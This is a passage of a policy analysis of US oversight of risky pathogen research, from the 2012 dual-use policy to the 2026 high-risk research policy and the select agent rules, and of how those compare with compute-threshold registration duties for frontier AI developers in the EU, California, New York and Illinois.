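The policies grew out of a dispute over two bird flu studies. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity examined two unpublished papers reporting that researchers had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The board first wanted the journals to leave out some details, then voted in March 2012 for full publication. By then it was obvious that the government had no general policy on whether to fund such work.

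The US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012. Funding agencies had to look for projects that combined any of 15 listed agents with any of seven kinds of result, such as making an agent easier to spread. Other projects needed no further review. If a project qualified as dual-use research of concern, the agency weighed its risks and benefits and could require safeguards or refuse funding. A second policy, in September 2014, told universities and other funded institutions how to oversee these projects. All 15 agents were already select agents, so almost every affected institution had already registered, and the two policies could hardly have changed the number of institutions in the field.

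In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House took a more drastic step and paused funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The health department ended the pause for its own grants in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. The framework had no list of agents and applied to any project likely to enhance a pathogen into one that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. A committee above the funding agency reviewed these projects against eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein notes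 that no other department adopted an equivalent framework, so the pause continued everywhere else, and a scientist whom the health department turned down had no other federal department to ask for funding.

In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier policies into one with a wider scope. The new policy took effect on 6 May 2025 but barely operated. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, and on 7 May the *Implementation Update* (2025) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that the order superseded the agency's version of the policy. NIH also stopped accepting applications for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH (2025) ruled out exceptions and told all grant holders to check their own projects by the end of the month, which gave them 13 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of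 function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

The permanent replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven kinds of result and could have significant negative consequences for society, whatever the biological agent. It also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

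Some projects are not clearly dangerous but could potentially produce one of the seven results. They can still get money after the following steps:

1. The lead scientist attests in writing that the project may meet the definition, and prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with a committee at the institution.
2. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan to avoid the banned results.
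3. A single government review board makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
4. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year.

The board may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists attested that they needed no review. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must report each year on relevant projects funded from other sources. Those that take none are only strongly encouraged to comply, and warned that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money.

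The new system may not be running yet. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place. The deadline for setting up the review board was 18 October 2026. Two passages of the policy imply different deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH had apparently published no guidance by early December.

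### How many projects the policies stopped

| Policy | What it covered | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, from 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 projects halted, ten of them later exempted |
| Health department framework, from 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Four projects reviewed |
| Executive order, from May 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | 40 projects suspended, 172 further awards flagged |
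| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent | The 2025 suspensions continue |

The pause began with 18 projects. When it ended, the NIH director, Francis Collins, put the total at 21 and said that NIH had exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Only two of the remaining 11 later went through review under the 2017 framework. The other nine may have ended, changed, or not met the new definition.

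According to Epstein, the health department approved the two projects left over from the pause, with changes to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. It funded the third, submitted in 2019, without the parts that would have enhanced a pathogen, and rejected the fourth in 2024. The framework's designers were surprised that only four projects came up for review in seven years.

The figure of four is also hard to reconcile with a survey that Epstein cites, in which Gillum and colleagues asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Several may have worked at the same institution, but their answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research. Epstein sees two possible explanations, neither of them reassuring. Either respondents misunderstood the definition,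 or most of this research escaped review. Misunderstanding seems more likely to explain most of the gap, because the definition was narrow and the term confusing. But nobody appears to have checked the 63 answers.

The number of reviews could also have been low because scientists avoided the topic. But avoidance would not explain the survey responses, which described work the respondents' institutions were doing.

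### Experiments that scientists stopped proposing

The best evidence of avoidance is a 2023 New York Times article by Benjamin Mueller and Sheryl Gay Stolberg, which the NZ Herald republished. Nearly two dozen virologists said that researchers across their profession were retreating from sensitive experiments. Some had stopped proposing such work because their plans were stuck in long and opaque reviews. One had waited more than a year for a decision on a proposal to study a mutation already present in viruses that were infecting thousands of people a day.

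The most detailed case is that of Troy Sutton, a newcomer who opened his laboratory at Pennsylvania State University in 2017. In 2018 he proposed a study of a bird flu virus, which NIH's expert reviewers recommended. In February 2020 the health department's committee was also satisfied, apart from a few clarifications. That summer, Sutton said, his contact at NIH told him that the agency would not fund the central experiments and mentioned the controversy in the news. An NIH official said instead that the proposal needed additional reviews and had arrived near the busy end of the financial year. In September 2021 NIH funded a safer version, which Sutton considered less informative.

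The process took about three years, much of the time a new professor has to earn tenure. Sutton now avoids the subject, saying he "stopped dreaming up those kinds of experiments."

Politics probably did at least as much as the review process to put people off this research. The committee had been willing to let Sutton's study go ahead. The rules had also stayed the same since 2017, while the retreat that the virologists described followed the argument over whether Covid had leaked from a laboratory. The US Agency for International Development cancelled a $125 million programme to collect animal viruses after two senators demanded its end, although the programme included no gain-of-function experiments. A Peruvian microbiologist had to dismiss four scientists as a result.

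Political limits on virus research have continued since. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that NIH has restarted a research programme but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers consider the ban at odds with the programme's purpose.

Two dozen interviews can't show how common avoidance was, particularly since scientists who carried on as before had less reason to talk to a reporter. But Berger and colleagues heard something similar before Covid, and their 2018 study lists scientists moving to unregulated topics as one possible effect of slow reviews.

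No study appears to have compared publications, grants or careers before and after the 2014 pause, though one should be possible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers with US affiliations contributed to about half of the gain- and loss-of-function publications it identified from 2000 to mid-2022. (Loss-of-function research weakens or removes a property of an organism.) A study could use the other half as a comparison group, allowing a year or two after the pause began for papers already under way to be published.

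### Why tuberculosis research was caught

Researchers could study tuberculosis without falling under the earlier rules, because neither the select agent list nor the 2012 policy included it. Yet tuberculosis projects made up about half of the 40 that the government suspended in 2025, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Many were for basic research into new drug and vaccine targets.

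The 2025 order applied to any pathogen and depended on what the experiment might produce, so scientists could not avoid it by switching to an unlisted pathogen. It also reached scientists who had never needed a select agent certificate, in a field that few people associate with pandemics caused by laboratory accidents.

The reach of oversight also depended on who applied the definition. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the allergy and infectious disease institute listed potentially dangerous projects, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a letter in which Memoli flagged 172 further awards for potential suspension. If none of these overlapped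 with the 40, the broader reading covered 212 awards, more than five times as many as the narrower one. It is unclear how many of the 172 awards NIH later suspended.

### Are the policies too vague or too weak?

Critics of the policies can cite that disagreement within NIH as evidence that scientists cannot tell in advance what the government will stop. The 2026 policy does not settle the matter, because a project has the potential for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", and the policy does not give a number for that likelihood. Careful scientists could disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial, and an institution can lose its funding over a wrong answer.

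Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". His comment carries particular weight because he supports the policy's aim. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy was meant to chill all kinds of infectious disease research.

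CSET found that scientists use the same experimental procedures to strengthen and weaken pathogens, often in a single study, so restrictions on gain-of-function research can also affect research with the opposite aim. In a July 2025 letter, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the paused research already had a high level of scrutiny and warned that the pause could drive researchers out of their fields. A year later, the society's chief strategy officer said that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

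ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defends the government's new policy as one clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones. Having one policy and one board should help, but the standard remains subjective because people still have to judge how likely a result is and how much harm it could do.

Some scientists object to any rule that depends on an experiment's expected result, because they do experiments to find out what will happen. Epstein points out that a review that waited for the result would come after the risk had been taken, so a policy meant to prevent accidents has to rely on reasonable expectations.

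The argument for stricter control starts from the size of the possible harm. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. On average, it would kill ten people a year, nearly all of whom had no say in the research. At odds of one in a billion, the average would be one death a century, and even a modest contribution to a vaccine could outweigh that. Much of the dispute is about which odds are closer to the truth. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that the risks are hard to calculate and that scientists disagree about the benefits.

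Before 2024, critics of the oversight could point out that the health department's committee kept its members and deliberations secret, had reviewed only four projects, and had no power over private research. A commentary described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the restrictions of the time "insufficient to ensure safety and security". *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 defence of the field by virologists, argued that the vast majority of virology experiments could not enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential and that the rare exceptions already faced stringent oversight. Four reviews in seven years could mean that such experiments are rare, or that the government was missing them.

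The 2024 policy came closest to satisfying both camps. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in a New York Times article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the reviews. Gronvall was also largely positive. Because the policy was replaced, nobody will find out how well it would have worked.

### Does review favour large institutions?

Reviewing a project costs far less than guarding a building. The direct burdens that Berger and colleagues attributed specifically to research review were staff time and the frustration of researchers, who found it redundant and felt that it stigmatised their work. They also warned that the time required depends on how many proposals an institution screens, even if few need full review. A university that spends half an hour on each of 500 proposals uses 250 hours, even if only two go further. Because this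 time grows with the amount of research, it favours large institutions less than the cost of walls and alarms does.

Setting up a committee is a fixed cost. Most large universities already have a biosafety committee that can take on extra duties, so review favours them a little. The 2026 policy may increase this advantage, because the new committees need at least five qualified members with no conflict of interest in the research under review. A large university can find them on campus, but a company whose six scientists all work on the same project would have to look outside.

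How much this matters depends on which of two inconsistent passages in the policy applies. One requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research could be dangerous. The other requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-science funding. Under the second, a small college with a single grant for plant genetics would need a five-person committee to review potentially dangerous experiments, even though it does none.

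The penalties, however, deter large institutions more, because they have more funding to lose. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science grants. The maximum five-year exclusion would cost it $1.5 billion, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of exclusion has an expected cost of $1.5 million. A cautious university would turn down a $500,000 project at those odds. For an institute with $10 million a year in grants, the expected cost would be only $50,000. The dollar figures and odds are invented, and a small institute might be less able to survive the penalty, but large universities still have a financial reason to avoid borderline projects.

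A pause also affects the leading groups in a topic first, because they are doing the experiments it stops. In a field of ten laboratories where two do 30% of the work each and eight do 5% each, the Herfindahl index is 0.20. If a pause halves the output of the two leaders and the others' output doesn't change, the index falls to 0.13. The field looks less concentrated, but it produces 30% less and is no easier for newcomers to enter.

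But if small laboratories can't survive the interruption and four of the eight also close, the index rises to 0.22, higher than before the pause. There is some evidence that short funding gaps do lasting damage to laboratories that depend on one grant. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax and earnings records to follow staff in laboratories with a single major NIH grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the probability that a person was no longer working in the United States rose by three percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%.

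The study examined ordinary delays in renewing grants, and a suspension over safety might have different effects. But the suspensions of 2025 have lasted much longer than 30 days. A large group with several grants can move its staff to another project during a suspension, while a new investigator with one grant may have to lay staff off. This is the most plausible way for dual-use policy to favour incumbents. Testing it would require a list of the suspended awards showing how many other grants each laboratory had.

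The most dangerous experiments were probably already concentrated in a few laboratories. When the pause ended in 2017, Collins said they were possible only in "a very few places" with the highest level of containment, according to The Scientist's *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens*. Review can explain little of this concentration, because few institutions could afford such a laboratory even without it.

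A further change could bring project oversight closer to registration. NIH-supported institutions already have to register a biosafety committee with the agency if they work with genetically modified organisms or certain other genetic material. Under a draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August, they would instead need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, which would last four years. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would extend to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research.

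Getting an approval is harder than making a filing, and an institution without a committee or written procedures would have to create them first. Even so, the draft would probably deter far fewer newcomers than the select agent rules do, because most newcomers would not have to build anything.

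## What security did the rules gain, and could they have cost less?

The select agent rules made it harder to obtain a dangerous pathogen by fraud, and they gave investigators a better idea of where to look after an attack. It is much less clear that having fewer laboratories made the country safer. By 2009 the government had proposals for getting similar security with less burden, but it acted on only some of them.

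### The security record

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release is an accident that exposes someone or lets the agent out of its main containment. Morse cites a count of 727 reports between 2004 and 2010, of which 639 were releases, 88 were losses and none were thefts. Laboratories made 3,412 transfers in those years, and investigators confirmed only one of the 88 losses, a sample of the Valley fever fungus that disappeared in transit. The FBI concluded that the sample was destroyed during processing at a commercial shipping facility.

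The figures for 2024 are similar. The Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft and nine of loss. One of the nine items was later found, and the other eight reports resulted from poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory.

The 18 people barred in 2024 are also weak evidence that the rules averted danger. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions and three used illegal drugs. One was under indictment, and a court or similar body had found the last mentally unfit. None of the recorded reasons was involvement in terrorism. The checks may well keep out some unreliable people, but the recorded reasons give little reason to think that those barred were planning attacks.

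Forgotten samples are more worrying. In January 2024 the CDC wrote that there had been at least 100 reports since 2003 of institutions discovering select agents they were not registered to possess. Many samples came from studies by former staff. Some were labeled with obsolete names, and some came from laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

That is about five discoveries a year, and the true number of forgotten samples must be higher, because a vial is counted only if someone finds, recognises and reports it. Unregistered possession can bring criminal penalties, so a finder has some reason to destroy the vial and say nothing. People who leave the field in a hurry may add to the number by leaving samples behind. In September 2026 the government proposed a dedicated form for reporting discoveries, according to the training company Learn Laws (*Centers for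 Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, 2026).

### Why a quiet record proves little

If nobody steals a pathogen, that could mean the rules worked or that nobody tried. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) adds a third possibility, that the government may be worrying about the wrong threat. The government requested the report after the FBI announced its conclusion about the anthrax letters.

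Thefts were also rare before the rules, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the rules worked. If thefts had averaged one every ten years and the rules changed nothing, the chance of seven years without a theft would still be e^(−7/10), or about 50%.

Some thefts might also go unnoticed because microbes multiply. A thief needs only an invisible trace from a vial to grow a large culture, and the number of vials stays the same. The council therefore recommended that laboratories stop counting vials of living agents except when shipping them, and instead record who has access to which agents and when. It kept the counts for toxins, which don't multiply. This would have saved both newcomers and incumbents time with almost no loss of security. But the programme still enforces inventory rules, and in 2024 it referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records.

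A better argument for the rules is that they closed two known gaps. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris used a false letterhead to get plague bacteria. Today he would need a registration certificate, and the supplier would need government approval for the shipment. In 2001 the FBI could not get a complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax, and it could now get a far better one. Both gains come from registration and shipment controls, which cost much less than guards, barriers and alarms.

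The council wanted an independent evaluation of the whole programme, including whether it had made researchers harder to recruit and which experiments it had prevented. It warned against making policy from "dueling anecdotes". No evaluation on that scale appears to have followed, which is one reason the effects on the field are still uncertain.

### Would fewer laboratories be safer?

Any laboratory that holds anthrax could have a theft or an accident. This worried officials as the United States built more high-containment laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* reported in 2009 that the country's maximum-containment space, existing and planned, had grown an estimated twelvefold since 2004. Nobody knew how many laboratories there were one level below. One federal survey found 277, and a later estimate put the total at 630,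 including maximum-containment laboratories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that each high-containment facility carried some risk, so the total risk rose with every new one.

The health department's inspector general also found that 11 of 15 universities and all eight of the state, local, private and commercial laboratories it examined did not fully comply with the rules. Three of those eight laboratories then gave up their registration. If the sites that leave are the ones with the weakest security, risk falls by a larger proportion than the number of sites.

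How much safer depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose each site adds a yearly risk a, from break-ins and mishandled shipments, and each person with access adds a risk b. With N sites and M people, the total is roughly

aN + bM

If ten sites with 20 people each merge into five with 40 each, the risk that depends on the number of sites halves, but the risk from insiders doesn't change, because 200 people still have access. Closing sites reduces the risk from insiders only if fewer people end up with access, which usually means doing less research.

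The anthrax letters suggest that the second term matters a great deal. The National Research Council recounts that in August 2008 the FBI announced it had concluded that the sender was a researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases. No court tested that conclusion, because the suspect had died. If the FBI was right, the deadliest known misuse of a select agent in the United States came from an established military laboratory, which a register of institutions would have included. It was also the kind of site that would survive any plan to concentrate the work. One case can't show that large laboratories are riskier than small ones, but it is a good reason to doubt that being an incumbent makes a laboratory safer.

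Stricter screening would not easily solve this. Suppose one in 10,000 people with access is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, the test would probably catch the dangerous person but would also flag about 500 innocent people. The council concluded that no single test could screen out every potential terrorist. It put more hope in training colleagues to notice the warning signs that usually precede an insider's attack. The Tier 1 rules later required a version of this training.

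Closing laboratories also does nothing about pathogens outside them. Many select agents live in American soil, animals or insects. In 2024 laboratories reported finding plague bacteria in nine animal specimens and the tularaemia bacterium in 68. Morse agrees with critics that someone with some microbiological training could isolate many of the agents from nature, so controls on laboratories may give a false sense of security. Laboratory controls still help, because finding a microbe, confirming its identity and checking that it is virulent take skill and time that a labelled vial of a well-studied strain would save. The controls therefore matter most for agents that are hard to find, such as smallpox, which no longer circulates.

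Losing diagnostic laboratories could make an attack harder to detect. The Laboratory Response Network, a national network of testing laboratories, was intended partly to give every state a laboratory that could handle dangerous pathogens. The Congressional Research Service counted 127 registered state and local government laboratories in February 2009, and 66 remained at the end of 2024. There is no direct evidence that detection has become slower, and a state may need only one good laboratory. But with fewer laboratories, samples may have to travel further, and there is less spare capacity in an outbreak.

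Patients' samples will also reach hospitals whether or not those hospitals are registered. Of the 945 people who received health checks or treatment after possible exposures in 2024, 876 worked at unregistered institutions. None of them became ill. Many hospital staff don't know that a sample contains a select agent until they have handled it, so removing registered sites does little to protect them.

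In Canada, more than 1,000 facilities hold licences, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. The only report of a theft there between 2018 and 2022 was a false alarm, which an institution filed after a student threatened to steal an agent (*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). This is only weak evidence that a country can have many sites without many thefts, because Canada also licenses work with much milder organisms, which fewer people would want to steal.

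Closing careless laboratories probably makes the public safer, but the security case for closing competent ones is weak. When a competent laboratory closes because it can't pay for alarms, and its work moves to a larger institution, the security gain is small and the loss to diagnosis or research may be larger.

### Visitors, inspections and advice

Accepting the vetting that visiting scientists have already passed at their home institutions would be a simple way to help them. One FBI check can already support approval at several institutions, though the totals for 2024 imply that at most 323 people, under 4% of those approved, had approval at more than one. Institutions' own assessments are the larger obstacle, and most institutions were still repeating them for visitors when Berger and colleagues did their interviews.

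Accepting those assessments would help people move between registered institutions, but it would do little for a scientist at an unregistered university, who has no assessment to bring. It would also carry some risk, because an institution that misjudged a staff member would pass the mistake on to every laboratory that person visited.

More consistent inspections would help newcomers most, since incumbents have had years to learn what inspectors accept. The National Research Council heard of an inspector who rejected an "Emergency Response Plan" because the checklist called for an "Incident Response Plan", then accepted it once the laboratory changed the title. Uncertainty about physical security led to more expensive mistakes. The 2005 rule required institutions to match their protection to the risk, but contractors recommended different solutions for similar sites. Designers were often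 overcautious and built far more than they needed.

The council proposed minimum physical standards that all the agencies would share, and better training for inspectors. Clear standards need not weaken security, although a minimum set too high would burden low-risk sites. The government has partly adopted these proposals. The Tier 1 rules specify barriers and response times, and the health and agriculture departments made 53 of their 196 inspections jointly in 2024. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 88% of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days, but this figure doesn't measure whether different inspectors would judge the same laboratory alike.

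The council also wanted a standing advisory committee of researchers, laboratory directors and safety specialists to advise on the list, help write guidance and oversee the evaluation. The committee could have made entry easier or harder. Members from small laboratories might have pointed out rules that only a large university could follow. But the council wanted members who already worked in the field, and they might have seen little wrong with rules that kept competitors out. Public meetings would have limited that danger, and an advisory committee would not by itself have reduced security.

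The government does not appear to have created the committee. It relied instead on panels of federal officials. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* revisits those panels' recommendations. Outsiders can still comment on proposed rules, but officials have usually settled the main design by then.

### Paying for compliance

The public could pay directly for the security it wants at plague laboratories. The council recommended a separate category of federal funding for security and compliance, so that these costs would not compete with research. It pointed to the research ships that American universities operate. The operator divides a ship's yearly running costs by its days at sea, and the funding agencies pay that daily rate for each project.

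This remedy gives up no security and might improve it, because an institution short of money may leave safety posts empty. It would also be cheap compared with the research budget. In 2005 the government estimated the cost of the rules at $16 million a year across all institutions. Federal spending on civilian biodefence was $5.4 billion in 2008, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, so covering the whole cost would have taken about 0.3% of it. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, the share would be about 3%.

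The effect on entry would depend on who received the money. Grants to existing facilities would keep small incumbents open but might not help newcomers, whose highest costs come before they open. Shared laboratories may help newcomers more. The council visited a regional biodefence centre at Harvard where a federal grant covered nearly all the costs and researchers could use the high-containment laboratory for free. A newcomer could work there without building its own laboratory.

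The government supported some centres like this one but did not adopt the general scheme, and universities still had no such grants nearly a decade later.

### Shortening the list

Taking an agent off the list removes the whole burden, so it should help newcomers more than any change to the paperwork. How much security is lost depends on the agent. One of the three *Brucella* species removed in 2025 was among the first biological weapons the United States developed, in the 1950s. But *Brucella* infections rarely spread between people, respond to antibiotics and kill only 1–2% of patients even without treatment, so removing the three species seems worth the added risk.

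Some commenters on the proposal disagreed. One warned that hospitals might stop reporting exposures to *Brucella*, which causes more laboratory infections than any other organism that clinical laboratories report to public health laboratories. Staff safety is a fair concern, but a rule designed to stop terrorists is an expensive way to address it.

The main problem with this remedy is that it is slow. The council had asked for a way to change the list without unnecessary delay, but removing *Brucella* took almost five years from the CDC's first request for comments, which could be most of a new professor's time before tenure.

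### Did Tier 1 lighten the load?

The council's most important proposal was to grade the agents by their potential as weapons and set requirements accordingly. It argued that a single list of more than 80 agents spread attention too thinly and could leave the country less secure. The government partly adopted the proposal. It gave holders of Tier 1 agents extra duties but did not create lighter duties for the agents with the least potential as weapons.

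The CDC defended that approach as recently as 2024, when it refused commenters' requests to relax the inventory and testing rules for the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin. It said that anyone registered for a select agent must meet all the requirements for it. In the same document, it proposed taking these bacteria out of Tier 1 because they don't normally cause disease themselves. That change would help only laboratories that don't also hold the toxin, because the toxin would stay in Tier 1 and still carry the extra duties.

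The ordinary duties have also grown since 2012, for example through the 2017 rules on inactivating agents. In 2024 the CDC proposed annual training for people who routinely work near select agents but don't have access to them. COGR, an association of more than 200 research universities and institutes, asked in its *Response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) whether the requirement would cover people who clean the corridor outside a lab. The government put off the decision. According to the Federal Register notice of the final rule, it will address the proposals that did not concern the list of agents in a separate action.

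Some holders of lower-risk agents got relief in 2012, when the government removed their agents from the list. The list had more than 80 entries in 2009 and 65 by the time Morse wrote, though changes in how the government groups agents could explain part of the difference. The agriculture department's companion rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002 Biennial Review and Republication* (Federal Register, 2012), dropped or exempted some plant agents.

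Tier 1 may also have kept the government from applying tighter insider controls to every listed agent, since pressure for such controls was strong after the FBI announced its conclusion about the anthrax letters. In 2024, applying them to every agent would have meant extra duties for the 111 registered entities that held no Tier 1 agent. But compared with the rules already in force, the reform mainly added duties for Tier 1 agents, and it did not reduce the work for laboratories that kept lower-risk listed agents.

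A real lower tier could have helped small institutions a lot. In the earlier example, halving the fixed cost would reduce the number of people an institution needed to break even from 30 to 15. The lower tier could have kept the register, the FBI checks and the approval of shipments, while dropping much of the physical security and paperwork. Some agents would then have been easier to steal, but mostly ones that a thief could find in nature or that doctors can treat.

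## What registration do AI developers and owners of compute face?

As of December 2026, no company in the United States or the European Union needs the government's permission to train an AI model. The EU requires developers of the largest models to notify it, and from 1 January 2027 New York and Illinois will require the biggest developers to register. Stricter schemes exist only as bills and proposals. Owners of computing clusters have even fewer duties, because a US federal plan to make them report lapsed in 2025.

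### Why the rules count computation

Most of these rules apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators measure it in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For the usual kind of language model, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in the American laws.

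A developer can calculate how much computation training will use before it starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Computation also indicates how much a developer spends. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, more than almost any university or start-up could spend on one model. New York's law originally also had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. With these hypothetical figures, the computation and cost thresholds would have covered much the same models.

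Unlike the select agent list, which names organisms that experts already consider dangerous, a compute threshold applies to models before anyone knows whether they are dangerous, so it will include some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones. If the price of computation halves every two years, a model that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in four years, and a fixed threshold will reach much smaller companies. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a model below the threshold may eventually do what only models above it can do now.

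European law allows for both kinds of mistake. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that training above 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that a model matches the most advanced ones. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. That is only the earliest date for asking, but it compares well with the almost five years it took to remove *Brucella* from the select agent list.

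Companies that adapt someone else's model are harder to classify. New York's law counts computation from the original training run as well as from later changes, so a lightly adapted version of a very large model could qualify as a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation, so a start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a free model seems to be outside the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did.

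### Europe's two-week notice

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run is finished. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Commission must publish a list of the models.

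Filing the notice costs little, but it confirms that heavier duties apply. Developers of listed models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small companies are not exempt from the notice, though few could afford to develop a model that requires it.

A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps define which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Developers between the two thresholds must prepare documents but normally don't have to send a notice, so a company growing towards the frontier takes on the European duties in two steps.

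### California requires publication

California became the first American state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, are to publish safety frameworks and reports on models, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law distinguishes frontier developers, who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, from large frontier developers, who also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

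California's SB 53 has no register of AI developers, so the state learns who they are from what they publish and report. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### New York and Illinois add a register

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

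The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if its details change or it transfers a model to a new owner. The regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, publishes the list of companies that have filed.

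The register mainly records who the developers are and who owns them. None of the listed items describes a model, its training or its safety, though the office can ask for more information and the same law requires large developers to publish much of it elsewhere.

Companies must file before they start the work, so this duty is stricter than the European notice. It still isn't a licence, because the law gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement over doubts about the company's competence, inspect the premises before work starts, or cancel a registration. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus any fees it owes. That adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million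 for each later one. These larger penalties may well apply to the disclosure statement too.

Because the test is based on revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing does not have to register, whatever models it trains. It must still publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. However, the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear how the state would enforce those duties against other developers. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up that belongs to a large company is not exempt. New York's accredited universities are exempt when they do academic research.

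The fee could become the largest predictable cost of registering. The law divides the office's costs among companies in "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether those shares are equal or proportional to something such as revenue. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies paid equally, each would owe $500,000.

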